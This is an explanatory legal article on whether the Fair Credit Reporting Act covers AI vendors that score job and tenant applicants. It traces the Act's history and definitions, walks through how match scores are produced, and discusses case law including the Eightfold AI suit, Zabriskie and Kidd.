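# How US consumer reporting law applies to AI vendors that score job and rental applicants

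## The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the companies that score applicants

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) is a 1970 US federal law regulating companies that gather facts and opinions about people and sell reports on them to lenders, insurers, employers and landlords. It is best known as the law governing credit bureaus such as Equifax and TransUnion, but it covers more than credit. Many employers and landlords now buy software that reads an application, compares it with data about other people and returns a score. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which sells such software, arguing that its scores are reports covered by the FCRA.

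### Why Congress passed the Act

In the 1960s the consumer reporting industry operated under almost no public supervision. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who introduced the bill on January 31, 1969, spent much of his speech describing the industry's size. According to his figures in the Congressional Record (1969), the members of one trade association of credit bureaus held files on more than 110 million people, in a country of about 200 million, and issued over 97 million reports in 1967. Those files mostly covered debts, lawsuits and arrests. But the Retail Credit Company of Atlanta, later renamed Equifax, investigated people who applied for insurance or a job, and its dossiers on 45 million people recorded drinking, marital quarrels, adultery and general reputation. A typical investigation took 30 minutes, and much of the material came from neighbors.

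People often did not know they had a file. Until shortly before the speech, Retail Credit's standard contract had forbidden its customers to tell anyone which company had reported on them, so an applicant whom a neighbor had falsely called an alcoholic would not know whom to confront. Proxmire also described retailers that set applications aside without sending a rejection, so applicants could not tell whether the store had refused the application, lost it or not yet read it. He doubted that 99 percent of the files were right, but calculated that even then the other 1 percent would cover over a million people.

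Computers added to the alarm about credit bureaus. According to *Database Panic*, a history of the industry's computerization, the bureaus lagged behind banks and big retailers until 1965, when Credit Data Corporation opened the first computerized bureau in Los Angeles and its rivals hurried to catch up. Four years later the company had 20 million files on tape. In October 1970, Representative Leonor Sullivan of Missouri warned the House that a person could have "his life and character reduced to impersonal 'blips'" inside "a stolid and unthinking machine" (Congressional Record, 1970). Plaintiffs now quote this passage against AI vendors. The description fits those vendors fairly well, but Sullivan was describing a data bank that holds a wrong or stripped-down record, not a model that makes predictions, so how much the passage helps a plaintiff is open to argument.

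The Senate attached the Act to a House bill about secret foreign bank accounts, and the House never debated the Act on its own. In negotiations between the two chambers, Sullivan's side lost a proposal to let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government's general consumer protection agency, write rules under the Act. It also lost a proposal to make every reporting company notify people, once, that it held an active file on them. Sullivan did win a requirement that anyone who turns down an applicant because of a report must name the company that supplied it, without waiting for a written request.

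Representative Brown of Michigan complained that the definitions were "so vague" that nobody could be certain who counted as a reporting agency. Members of the House and Senate already disagreed about whether the term covered a local hotel association that shares guest information with its members. The Act became law on October 26, 1970, with the vague definitions still in it.

### What the 1996 amendments added for job applicants

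According to the FTC's *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011), the original Act put its duties on the reporting companies, except for some notices that users of reports had to send. An employer could buy a report on an applicant without the applicant's permission until Congress amended the Act in 1996. A U.S. Senate committee report of December 1995, on an earlier version of the amendments, gives two reasons for the change. Employers' access to the files might invade people's privacy, and people might lose jobs because of errors in the files.

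*Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires an employer to tell the applicant in a separate written document that it may obtain a report, and to get the applicant's written permission. The employer must certify to the reporting company that it has done both. Before it denies the applicant or makes another decision against them because of the report, which the Act calls "adverse action," it must give them a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. Practitioners call this step the pre-adverse action notice.

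Renters also gained protection, though less than job applicants did. The FTC had earlier read the Act to mean that refusing to rent someone an apartment was not an adverse action, and the committee drafted its definition of the term to end that reading. But only employers must give applicants a copy of the report before deciding against them. A landlord may reject an applicant first and send the notice afterwards.

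### Who does what under the Act

The Act assigns people and companies to four roles. If a person makes a car payment late and the lender reports it, the person is the consumer and the lender is a furnisher of data. The credit bureau that adds the late payment to the person's file is a consumer reporting agency, roughly a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people, for a fee or cooperatively, to supply reports on them to others. It sells consumer reports, which are communications bearing on such things as a person's credit, character or reputation that help someone decide whether that person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose listed in the Act. The employer or landlord that buys the report and makes the decision is the user.

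A company that scores applicants does not fit neatly into this scheme. Much of its data comes from the applicant's own résumé. If it also copies a public profile from a website, the website's owner arguably hasn't furnished anything. The company may also argue that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it only makes a tool that employers use to evaluate their own applicants.

The Senate refused to give the FTC rulemaking power in 1970, so for decades the agency explained the Act in other ways, including more than 430 staff opinion letters. The letters were not binding, and while some courts relied on them, others disregarded them. Congress gave the FTC power to write rules on particular subjects in 2003. After the financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over most of the rulemaking and interpretation of the Act on July 21, 2011.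 The FTC kept a few topics, such as how businesses must dispose of reports and watch for signs of identity theft.

Enforcement authority overlaps much more. The U.S. Code's *Administrative enforcement* authorizes the FTC to act against consumer reporting agencies and everyone else the Act covers, except where it assigns enforcement to another regulator, mainly for banks. The CFPB can also enforce the Act, and the same section lets a state's chief law enforcement officer sue. Consumers can sue too. The FTC brought 87 enforcement actions in the Act's first 40 years, about two a year, against an industry that was already issuing tens of millions of reports before the Act existed. That left ample room for private suits. Some states also have their own statutes, such as California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) of 1975.

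### What screening vendors sell

A screening vendor is a company whose product scores, ranks or filters applicants for an employer or a landlord. The oldest product is the background check, in which the vendor searches court records, confirms past jobs and degrees and sometimes adds a credit history. Retail Credit did much the same work, except that it also interviewed neighbors, and there is no serious dispute that the FCRA covers background checks. Tenant screening uses similar records, plus eviction filings, and often reduces them to one number or a recommendation to accept or decline.

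Résumé matching is newer. The vendor compares each application with the job description and returns a match score, a prediction of how well the applicant will fit the job. Other vendors sell tests, timed games or recorded video interviews and use software to grade the answers. These vendors may need no outside records, because the applicants produce all the data themselves. Whether the Act applies depends heavily on where the information comes from.

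Daniel Cohen, a lawyer who represents consumers in disputes over background checks, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026) that more than 95 percent of US employers run them. Figures for automated scoring are less reliable. According to Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), the suit against Eightfold, nearly two-thirds of companies with more than 5,000 employees use AI to screen out candidates, and 38 percent use it to match and rank them. Both figures come from a March 2023 newspaper article, so they are probably low by now.

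A more recent LinkedIn survey, cited by the employment law firm Ogletree, found that 93 percent of recruiters plan to use more AI in 2026 and 66 percent plan to use more for pre-screening interviews. The survey measured intentions, and LinkedIn sells recruiting software. None of these figures gives the share of applicants whom software ranked too low for anyone to review, which would be the most useful figure.

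### From application to ranked list

An employer might receive 1,000 applications for 10 openings in the same job. Reading them all at five minutes each would take a recruiter 83 hours. If the employer instead pays a vendor to score every applicant from 0 to 5, and its recruiters read only the top 50, the reading takes about four hours.

The vendor's software first parses each application, extracting job titles, employers, dates, degrees and skills from a document or web form and sorting them into fields. An unusual layout can cause errors, such as a misread date that creates a false two-year gap, and these errors affect every later step. Some vendors then add material the applicant did not include, such as a public professional profile or an application the same person made to another of the vendor's customers.

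Next the software turns the fields into numbers, which engineers call features. Some are easy to interpret, such as the share of required skills that appear in the résumé, whether the last job title is one step below the opening, and how closely the applicant's career resembles those of people who have done the job well. Embeddings are harder to interpret. These are long lists of numbers that a language model can produce from both the résumé and the job description, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. An insurance company's data scientist can then match an opening for a machine learning engineer even though the résumé and job description share few words.

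A trained model combines the features. Before any of the 1,000 people applied, the vendor collected past pairs of applicant and job whose outcomes it knew, and labeled each pair 1 if the outcome was good and 0 if it was not. It then adjusted the model to bring its estimates as close as possible to the labels. For a new applicant with features *x*, the model computes *p* = *f*(*x*), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of a good outcome.

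What *p* means depends on the label. If a 1 meant "got an interview", *p* estimates how likely past recruiters would have been to call this person, and the model has learned any habits those recruiters had, good or bad. If a 1 meant "was still doing well after a year", *p* is closer to what the employer presumably wants, but the vendor has such labels only for people who were hired. The vendor can describe either number as the likelihood of success.

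The software then converts *p* to the 0-to-5 scale. If it rounds to half points, there are only 11 possible scores for 1,000 people, so at least 91 of them must share one, and the cutoff after 50th place will very likely fall within a group of tied applicants. Something else then has to break the tie, which might be the unrounded *p* or who applied earlier.

Finally the software sorts the list, and the recruiters work down from the top. They open 50 applications and hire 10 people, so an applicant whose file they open has a one-in-five chance of a job, while the other 950 have no chance. The recruiters stop at 50 because they run out of time, not because anyone set a passing mark there. The applicant in 300th place gets a form email or silence, much like the shoppers in Proxmire's speech whose applications sat in a pigeonhole. The employer cannot tell whether that person was a poor candidate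 or a good one whose résumé the parser garbled.

A false debt on a credit report hurts the person it names, but an error in a ranked list can also hurt other applicants. If a mistake lifts someone from 200th place to 30th, the applicant in 50th place drops to 51st, even if that applicant's own data is flawless.

The FCRA raises two questions for the 950 applicants whose applications nobody opened. The first is whether the vendor that scored them is a consumer reporting agency, given that it sells software, works largely from the applicants' own résumés and leaves the hiring to the employer. The second is whether the Act's duties, if they apply, would amount to oversight of the model. Congress wrote those duties for files, in which a person can find a debt that belongs to somebody else and have the agency remove it. It is much less clear what error an applicant would look for in a score of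 2.5.

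## When a score about an applicant is a "consumer report"

An applicant has rights under the FCRA over a score only if the score is a consumer report or part of one. To be a consumer report, a communication must meet every part of the definition in 15 U.S.C. § 1681a(d). A consumer reporting agency must communicate "any information," in writing, orally or some other way. The information must bear on at least one of seven traits. Three of them concern credit (a person's worthiness, standing and capacity), and the other four are character, general reputation, personal characteristics and mode of living. It must also be used, expected to be used or collected, at least in part, as a factor in establishing the person's eligibility for personal credit or insurance, for "employment purposes" or for another purpose that § 1681b authorizes.

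The reference to an agency makes the definition circular, because the Act defines an agency by the consumer reports it furnishes. FTC staff concluded in 2011 that the two terms depend on each other and that courts must construe them together. A former boss who tells a new employer about an applicant has clearly not made a consumer report, because the boss is not an agency. Whether a software vendor is an agency is a separate and probably harder question. If we assume for now that it is, its score must still meet the rest of the definition.

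### Jobs, promotions and apartments

Under § 1681a(h), a report has employment purposes if someone uses it for "evaluating a consumer for employment, promotion, reassignment or retention as an employee." The Act therefore protects current employees as well as applicants. A score that predicts which employees will quit can be a consumer report if the employer uses it to choose whom to promote or keep. "Evaluating" is also broad, since an employer can evaluate someone without yet deciding anything.

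The definition does not mention housing, but it covers rentals through its reference to § 1681b, whose authorized purposes include a business transaction that the consumer initiates, such as applying for an apartment. FTC staff therefore count a report that helps a landlord choose a tenant as a consumer report, even if it contains no credit information. They also treat evictions, rent payments and the way a tenant looked after the premises as bearing on character, reputation or mode of living. A tenant score built from such records is fairly easy to classify as a consumer report, but a match score that a vendor computes from a résumé is harder to classify.

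### Predictions as information

A vendor can argue that "information" means facts somebody already knows, such as a conviction or a missed payment. A match score is a guess about whether an applicant will do well in a job she has never held, which nobody can look up.

Credit scores are the main problem with this argument. A credit score is also a prediction, of repayment, and FTC staff used it as their example when they wrote that consumer reports include an agency's "numerical or other evaluation of data." Opinions have long counted too. The law firm ZwillGen notes in *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) that courts have held that the Act covers investigative reports, which may consist of interviews, opinions and talk about someone's reputation. If a neighbor's opinion that a man drinks too much is information, a model's estimate that he will fail at a job seems to be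 information too.

The CFPB went further in October 2024 with *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions*, a circular to enforcement agencies. It stated that reports conveying scores of a worker's risk level or performance can be consumer reports. According to the technology news site Built In, the government rescinded that guidance in 2025. Applicants lost a useful citation, but the circular never bound companies or courts, and the comparison with credit scores does not depend on it.

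A better argument for the vendor is that the score gives the employer no new information. Eightfold made a similar argument in its motion to dismiss, summarized in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It argued that the Act does not reach software that analyzes what consumers themselves provide, for employers' internal use. On this view, the employer already has the résumé, and the score only condenses it. But the score also reflects outcomes for other people. Eightfold trains its model on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and positions, and a recruiter could not infer the outcomes of those pairings from one résumé. The vendor's argument is stronger as a claim about whether the employer or the vendor did the evaluating, which bears on whether the vendor is a consumer reporting agency.

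In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), the lawyer Jon Polenberg objects on different grounds, arguing that the suit stretches decades-old law to cover a problem that legislators should settle. That objection holds only if the law's existing words don't already cover a score. The applicants have the stronger argument here, because "any information" is about as broad as statutory language gets.

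### Fit and personal characteristics

Eightfold describes its Match Score as "not a stand-alone score for a candidate" but a measure of how well the candidate meets the requirements of a particular position. Kistler and Bhaumik quote this description in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, though it could serve the defense well. Suppose one résumé scores 4.5 for a payroll manager opening and 1.5 for a tax lawyer opening. The person is the same, so the three-point gap comes from the difference between the jobs and cannot be a personal characteristic.

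The applicants can answer by comparing two people for one job. A score depends on the person's features and on the job, including any adjustments the employer made when it set up the opening. Everyone on the list for payroll manager is scored for the same job, so if one applicant gets 4.5 and another gets 2.0, the whole difference comes from their features. A recruiter reads these scores side by side, so she sees them as differences between people.

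The words "bearing on" also help the applicants, because information can bear on a trait without naming it. FTC staff accept that employment records, education, driving records and professional licenses can bear on the seven traits, but say that a name, address and phone number alone do not bear on any of them. A score computed from job titles, skills and career history is much closer to an employment record than to contact details. One of Eightfold's features, "hireability," estimates how likely the candidate is to join a company like the one hiring, which is a prediction about the candidate's own behavior.

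Kistler and Bhaumik also point to Eightfold's privacy policy, which lets the company draw inferences about an applicant's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), by the law firm Akin, reports their allegation that the platform labels people "team player" or "introvert." Either label would plainly describe a personal characteristic. But the privacy policy shows what Eightfold allows itself to collect, not what goes into its scores, and the labels are so far only an allegation. The applicants probably don't need the policy or the labels to make their case.

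### Ranking and eligibility

The vendor's strongest argument rests on the meaning of "eligibility." In ordinary speech, a person is eligible for a job if she meets its requirements, such as holding a nursing license. A ranked list doesn't disqualify anyone, because the recruiter can start at the bottom or ignore the order. Similarly, she could sort applications by date, and nobody would say that doing so establishes eligibility.

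The statute's wording supports a broader reading than that. The information need only be used "in part" as "a factor" in deciding eligibility. Section 1681a(h) defines employment purposes in terms of evaluating a person, which is what a match score does. Credit scores are the standard example of a consumer report, yet they do not disqualify anyone either, since the lender picks the cutoff and may lend to someone below it.

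A ranking also affects applicants whom recruiters never reach. Eightfold's marketing, as Kistler and Bhaumik quote it, promises that recruiters can concentrate on "final decisions" instead of résumés. A vendor that sells a ranking as a way to avoid reading applications will struggle to argue that the ranking only affects the order of reading.

FTC staff consider a list of names and addresses a series of consumer reports if the compiler chose the people by a characteristic that is also used in eligibility decisions. Their example is a list of people who each have at least one active credit account, updated within the past six months. Even if the list doesn't mention credit, being on it conveys that information. By the same logic, a vendor that sent a recruiter 50 names chosen by score, without the scores, would still be conveying a judgment about each person. The comparison is imperfect because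 the staff were describing lists drawn from credit files. Their summary also does not have the force of a regulation.

Applicants have a harder case when an employer's recruiters read every application and never look at the score. The score may still be a consumer report if it was expected to be used in the hiring decision, because the statute does not require that it influenced anyone. But employers owe notices after a rejection only if the score contributed to it, which is difficult to argue when nobody looked at the score.

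### Communications the Act excludes

Section 1681a(d)(2) excludes certain kinds of communications from the Act even if they otherwise meet the definition of a consumer report. Four of these exclusions could matter to companies that score or investigate workers.

A report is not a consumer report if its information is "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the person it describes and whoever made it. For example, this exclusion covers a landlord who writes to another landlord that a tenant paid late four times. A National Law Review article suggested in February 2026 that the court in the Eightfold case might consider the exclusion. It fits match scores badly because a résumé mostly describes a person's dealings with past employers and universities, not with the vendor. Any data from an outside website makes the "solely" requirement even harder to meet.

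Test vendors have a better claim to the exclusion. If an applicant takes a timed test on the vendor's site and the vendor reports that she answered 31 of 40 questions correctly, it is arguably reporting only its own experience with her. If it instead reports that she is likely to be in the top tenth of salespeople, that prediction also depends on how other people did on the test and later at work. In its circular, the CFPB took the view that the exclusion does not cover reports that include algorithmic scores, but it gave little argument for this. The vendor could reply that it uses other people's results only to interpret her test. This seems to be an open question.

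Companies under common ownership can share information too. A bank may tell its insurance subsidiary that a customer missed payments, since that is the bank's own experience. It may also share other information, such as the contents of an outside report, if it first tells the customer clearly and gives her a chance to refuse. Few screening vendors can use this exclusion because they rarely share an owner with the employers that buy their scores, though a large landlord that bought its own tenant-screening company might try to use it.

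The employment agency exclusion in § 1681a(o) covers a recruiter who phones a candidate's former colleagues and passes on what they said to a client. It applies only to what would otherwise be an investigative consumer report, meaning one based on personal interviews with people who know the candidate. The recruiter must regularly place workers, have the candidate's consent both before collecting the information and before passing it on, and disclose the substance of the file if the candidate asks. A program that ranks résumés does not qualify because it conducts no interviews. An AI system that phones references would come closer if the company running it also placed workers and obtained consent.

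Finally, § 1681a(y) excludes communications to an employer about suspected misconduct at work. A warehouse that hires an investigator to find out whether an employee is stealing does not need the employee's written permission first, but it must give the employee a summary if it later acts against them. The exclusion also covers investigations into compliance with the employer's existing written policies. If a vendor could qualify by calling an employer's job requirements a written policy and its scores an investigation of whether applicants comply, the exclusion would also exempt most background checks, because most employers have some written policy on whom they will hire.

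### Why the buyer's purpose matters

The same data can be a consumer report in one sale and not in another. FTC staff give the example of a "skip tracer," someone who finds people who have moved. A report of past addresses that serves only to locate an uninsured driver is not a consumer report, because nobody uses it to decide whether the driver is eligible for anything. Similarly, if a company collects software engineers' profiles, with their job titles, cities and public code, only to invite people to conferences, selling one to a conference organizer falls outside the Act. Selling the same profile to an employer choosing among that engineer and three other applicants may well fall inside it.

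The statute does not specify whose expectation counts. FTC staff say a report can become a consumer report when the buyer later uses it for hiring or lending, but they protect a supplier that took reasonable steps to prevent such use and neither knew of it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Those steps might include requiring customers to certify that they will not use the reports for eligibility decisions, auditing them, and acting against those who break the promise. An unenforced clause in the terms of service would not be nearly enough.

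Information can meet the definition in a third way, by being "collected" for a covered purpose, and this limits what an agency can do with its data later. If a credit bureau gathers payment records for lenders, they remain consumer reports even when it sells them to advertisers. The CFPB noted in its circular that courts have held that agencies generally cannot furnish consumer reports for targeted marketing. So a company that gathered data for lenders may be breaking the law by selling it to marketers, though a company that gathers similar data only for marketing can make the same sale without regard to the FCRA. FTC staff also consider that adding information from a consumer report to another report makes the second one a consumer report.

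Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate them for other positions later. If so, that data is hard to describe as a neutral pool of professional profiles, because the applicants supplied it to get jobs.

### People searches, recruiter searches and driving scores

People-search sites sell addresses, relatives' names and sometimes arrest records to anyone who pays. Someone looking for an old classmate is not deciding anyone's eligibility, so a site with only such customers is outside the Act. Arrest records do bear on character and reputation, so the site is outside the Act only because of its purpose. A site that advertises its profiles as a way to vet job applicants plainly expects that use, which was the FTC's theory against the site Spokeo in 2012. Most sites are in between. They publish a disclaimer but have some landlords and small employers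 as customers. Under the staff's test, whether the Act covers them depends on what they know about their buyers and what they do when a buyer breaks the rules.

Recruiter searches are harder to classify. A recruiter asks for nurses with five years in intensive care near Tucson, and the software returns 200 people ranked by predicted fit, none of whom has applied. The vendor has a good argument that the ranking is not a consumer report, because there is no application to accept or reject. Compliance would also make little sense, because the employer would need written permission from 200 people before it knew who they were. But § 1681a(h) covers evaluating a person for employment and does not require that the person apply. Congress did include such a condition for rentals and other business transactions, which the consumer must initiate, so its absence for jobs may be deliberate.

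There is little case law on this. *California District Court Holds LinkedIn's Reference Searches* (2015), by the law firm Mintz, describes a federal magistrate judge's ruling for LinkedIn over searches that found an applicant's former colleagues, but those searches identified possible references and did not rate anybody. If a recruiter uses a list of scored candidates only to invite people to apply, the vendor probably wins. But once a nurse answers the invitation, she is an applicant, and the score's purpose changes if it is still next to her name when the recruiter chooses whom to interview.

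The CFPB's circular discussed the third case, a phone app that monitors how transportation workers drive and sends scores to the companies they work for. FTC staff already treat driving records as bearing on a person's characteristics, and a score that helps a company decide whom to keep has an employment purpose. The developer's best defense is that it recorded the driving itself and is reporting only its own experience with the driver. That defense might cover a plain log of speeds and hard braking, but it is less likely to cover a risk score that the developer computes with data from other employers' drivers.

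Even if the developer is a consumer reporting agency, what the Act covers depends on the buyer. For each use, the table assumes that the developer collects the data and expects to sell it for that use alone.

| Buyer and use | Consumer report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery company deciding which drivers to keep | Yes | Retention is an employment purpose |
| Insurer deciding whether to cover the driver's own car | Yes | The definition includes eligibility for personal insurance |
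| Insurer checking a claim after a crash | No | FTC staff read the Act to cover underwriting, not claims |
| Police looking for a suspect | No | Finding a suspect is not an eligibility decision |
| City buying average speeds for each road | No | The data does not identify any driver |

Few developers would build an app for just one of these customers. Once a developer sells scores to delivery companies for decisions about drivers, it has collected the data at least in part for employment, and it can no longer rely on the fact that it also sells the same scores for purposes the Act doesn't cover. Only the city's averages would clearly stay outside the Act.

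## When a software vendor is a "consumer reporting agency"

A match score is a consumer report only if it comes from a consumer reporting agency, so an applicant's rights over the score depend on whether the vendor is one. The U.S. Code, in § 1681a(f), defines an agency as any person that regularly engages, "in whole or in part," in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers. It must do this for fees or dues, or as a nonprofit cooperative, and "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties." It must also use some means of interstate commerce, which any company selling software over the internet does.

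A screening vendor has little basis for disputing several of these elements. "Person" includes corporations. Employers pay for subscriptions, and the definition doesn't require a separate fee for each report. "Regularly" excludes a consultant who vets one candidate for a friend, but not a company that scores applicants every day. Because of "in part," one product can make a large software company an agency, even if the company earns most of its money from payroll systems.

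The phrase "assembling or evaluating" is harder to apply. Either activity is enough. A company that gathers court records from 40 counties is assembling information, even if it offers no opinion on them. Grading a complete file that someone else supplied counts as evaluating. The company doesn't have to keep the information, since section 1681a(u) defines a "reseller" as an agency that merges data from other agencies' databases and maintains no database for producing new reports. So a vendor that deletes every résumé after scoring it could still be a consumer reporting agency.

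### Who makes the report

Eightfold told the court that it makes software that employers integrate into their own HR systems, according to MLex. The applicants' complaint, as quoted in JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*, describes "AI-powered tools that assemble and evaluate information on prospective employees." Both descriptions could be accurate. The legal question is whether the vendor makes a report and sells it to the employer, or the employer uses licensed software to make its own.

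If a recruiter types applicants' test results into a spreadsheet and writes a formula to rank them, the company that sold the spreadsheet has not evaluated anybody. FTC staff reasoned similarly in a 1997 letter about software that let users combine reports from the three big credit bureaus and remove duplicate entries. They wrote that the seller was not a consumer reporting agency because the customer did the assembling and evaluating. But they assumed that the seller would have no further connection with the information after the sale, which is rarely true of software that runs on the vendor's servers.

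Applicants can compare the vendor to a firm that employs 30 people to read résumés for 200 employers and score each one from 0 to 5. That firm would be evaluating information on consumers for a fee, and few people would say that the employers had merely used a tool. If the firm replaced its readers with a model, the employers would still send it the same résumés and get back the same kind of score. If the firm then stopped being a consumer reporting agency, it would have to be because somebody else now did the evaluating, and it isn't obvious who.

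### The mortgage software case

The leading precedent on licensed software concerns home loans. Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders, and its Desktop Underwriter program predicts whether it would buy a particular loan. The lender enters the borrower's details, buys a credit report from a credit bureau, imports it and receives a set of findings.

In 2008 Richard and Kristin Zabriskie sold their home in a short sale, meaning the creditor agreed to let them sell it for less than they owed. Fannie Mae's rules barred it from buying a borrower's loan for two years after a short sale and seven years after a foreclosure. The couple waited two years, then tried to refinance the mortgage on their next home. Lenders obtained eight findings from Fannie Mae's software, and three reported a foreclosure that had never happened. The credit bureaus had no code for a short sale, and Fannie Mae had programmed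 the software to treat one of the bureaus' payment codes as a sign of foreclosure.

The trial judge ruled that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency, and a jury awarded the couple $30,000. The Ninth Circuit reversed 2–1 in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), which binds federal trial courts in California and other western states. The majority assumed without deciding that Fannie Mae assembled or evaluated information, and ruled only on its purpose. They read "purpose" to mean what a company specifically intends, not the end result of its conduct. Fannie Mae intended to tell lenders which loans it would buy, even though some lenders inevitably used the findings to decide whether to lend.

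The court's first opinion, from January 2019, also held that Fannie Mae did not regularly assemble or evaluate consumer information, according to Justia's summary of *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). The amended opinion of October 2019 replaced it and left that question open. A vendor that cites the case to show that licensing software is not "evaluating" is therefore relying on a ruling the court withdrew.

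The ruling on Fannie Mae's purpose helps hiring vendors less than it might seem to. Fannie Mae's findings forecast its own decision about whether to buy a loan. A screening vendor sells scores to help employers choose whom to hire, and it is hard to name any other purpose for the product. The judges also relied on signs that Congress did not regard Fannie Mae as a consumer reporting agency, such as the fact that Congress designed it to deal with lenders and not with borrowers. Nothing similar keeps hiring vendors away from applicants, and some of them run the web page where people apply.

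Vendors have a stronger argument in the majority's remark that the findings contained no evaluation or information that the lender or a credit bureau had not already supplied. A vendor that works only from résumés would say the same of its scores. The majority treated the word "foreclosure" as a translation of the bureau's code. Judge Robert Lasnik, who dissented, pointed out that no credit report had mentioned a foreclosure, so the program had added new, false information. Turning a résumé into a score of 2.5 takes much more judgment than turning a code into a word, so it would be a stretch to call a match score mere translation.

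Lasnik also took up the question the majority had skipped, and concluded that Fannie Mae itself did the assembling and evaluating. The work took place on its network, and lenders reached the program through a portal. The license agreement made Fannie Mae the lender's agent for obtaining and evaluating credit data. Lenders could not reproduce the results from Fannie Mae's public guidelines, because the program weighed the factors with proprietary algorithms. Fannie Mae had compared its product to a tool, such as a measuring laser. Lasnik answered that Fannie Mae pointed the laser itself and sold the measurement, rather than the laser, along with an opinion on whether the distance was acceptable.

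Much of this is also true of hiring software that a vendor hosts. But Lasnik gave weight to Fannie Mae's own interest in the results, since it might buy the loan. He suggested that if Google had built the same program, a court would have to ask whether Google or the customer was doing the evaluating. A vendor with no stake in who gets hired resembles Google more than Fannie Mae. Because the vendor does no hiring itself, it is more likely to count as a consumer reporting agency under the majority's reasoning about purpose, but less likely under the dissent's reasoning about evaluating.

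Lasnik also rejected an argument that bears on the phrase "third parties." Fannie Mae claimed that it and the lender were joint users of the credit data, and that companies deciding together on an application can share such data without becoming consumer reporting agencies. Lasnik replied that Fannie Mae's part ended when it delivered the findings. A hiring vendor would have even more difficulty with this argument, because it could hardly claim in court to share in a decision that it tells applicants is the employer's alone.

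### What the supplier must intend

In 2014 Lindsey Kidd was the top candidate for a job with Georgia's public health department. The department looked her up in CLEAR, a database of court records, licenses and similar information that Thomson Reuters sells mainly to government agencies and the police. The report falsely showed a theft conviction, and the department rejected her. She sued Thomson Reuters, but the Second Circuit ruled for the company in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters Corp.* (2019).

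The court, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it specifically intends to furnish consumer reports. Thomson Reuters had taken steps to avoid furnishing them. It marketed CLEAR for law enforcement, fraud prevention and identity checks, screened prospective subscribers, and required users to certify before each search that their purpose fell outside the Act. Subscribers ran 144 million searches between 2012 and 2016, of which 46, about one in three million, were reported as forbidden uses. The company closed the accounts behind 10 of those searches and required the users behind another 24 to certify again.

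The judges warned that a disclaimer alone would not have been enough. If a supplier knew that customers were making substantial use of its data for hiring or lending and did too little to stop them, a jury could infer that it intended this use. The intent requirement excludes many companies that hold large files on people. The judges cited a 2015 ruling by the appeals court in Chicago that a hospital company was not an agency, because it had assembled its patients' records to collect payment from insurers and the government.

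Thomson Reuters won because it tried to keep its product out of hiring, which a company that sells hiring software cannot claim. The court required an intent that the information "constitute" a consumer report, so such a vendor could still argue that it meant employers to use its scores but never thought of them as consumer reports. Accepting that argument would let a company escape the Act by misunderstanding it. The judges don't seem to have had this in mind, since they weighed evidence of which uses Thomson Reuters had tried to prevent, not how it interpreted the statute.

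### Information that people supply themselves

In *Sweet v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2015), a judge in the Northern District of California ruled for LinkedIn over its reference searches on four grounds, one of which was that LinkedIn was not acting as a consumer reporting agency. Tracee Sweet had applied for a hospitality job through the site. The employer told her it would hire her, then changed its mind after talking to references she had not supplied. The judge reasoned that members give LinkedIn their employment histories so that it will publish them. LinkedIn therefore gathers the histories to carry out its members' wishes, not to make consumer reports. He drew on the FTC staff's position that a company does not become an agency solely by passing on information, with the person's consent, to provide something the person requested.

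A job applicant also uploads a résumé for somebody else to read, so a vendor that only delivers résumés to employers looks much like LinkedIn in this case. But the applicant asked the vendor to deliver an application, while the employer asked for a score. The judge distinguished LinkedIn from Spokeo, the people-search site, partly because Spokeo's reports evaluated people's wealth and creditworthiness, and nothing indicated that those people had volunteered the information. A match score falls between the two because it is an evaluation, but of information that the applicant volunteered.

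The judge also held that the histories fell under the exclusion for "transactions or experiences," which is a generous reading of it. FTC staff had refused to apply the exclusion to a bank that wanted to pass on what customers wrote in loan applications. The judge distinguished those customers from LinkedIn's members because they had not supplied the information for the bank to share. A vendor could claim that applicants, like LinkedIn's members, supply at least their résumés for it to share. But the order is a trial court's, so no other judge has to follow it. LinkedIn also did not deny that it might be an agency for the other half of the search results, the information about possible references.

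### The Section 230 defense

An online vendor may argue that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act makes it immune whether or not it is a consumer reporting agency. Section 230 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. PublicData.com raised this defense against claims under the FCRA. The plaintiffs alleged that the site sold 50 million searches and reports a year, based on its short summaries of government records. One report listed criminal charges against a job applicant, Robert McBride, in a way that suggested convictions, although prosecutors had dropped several of them.

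The trial judge dismissed all four claims, but the Fourth Circuit revived them in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022). Two of the claims were that the site had refused to give people copies of their own records and had not obtained the required certifications from employers. The court held that neither claim treated the site as a publisher. Publishers are liable for what they tell third parties, but the first claim concerned records the site withheld from the people they described. The second did not depend on any published information being improper. The other two claims did concern accuracy, but the immunity defense failed because the site had allegedly introduced the errors itself by removing the fact that prosecutors had dropped the charges. A company loses the immunity when it goes beyond ordinary editing and contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

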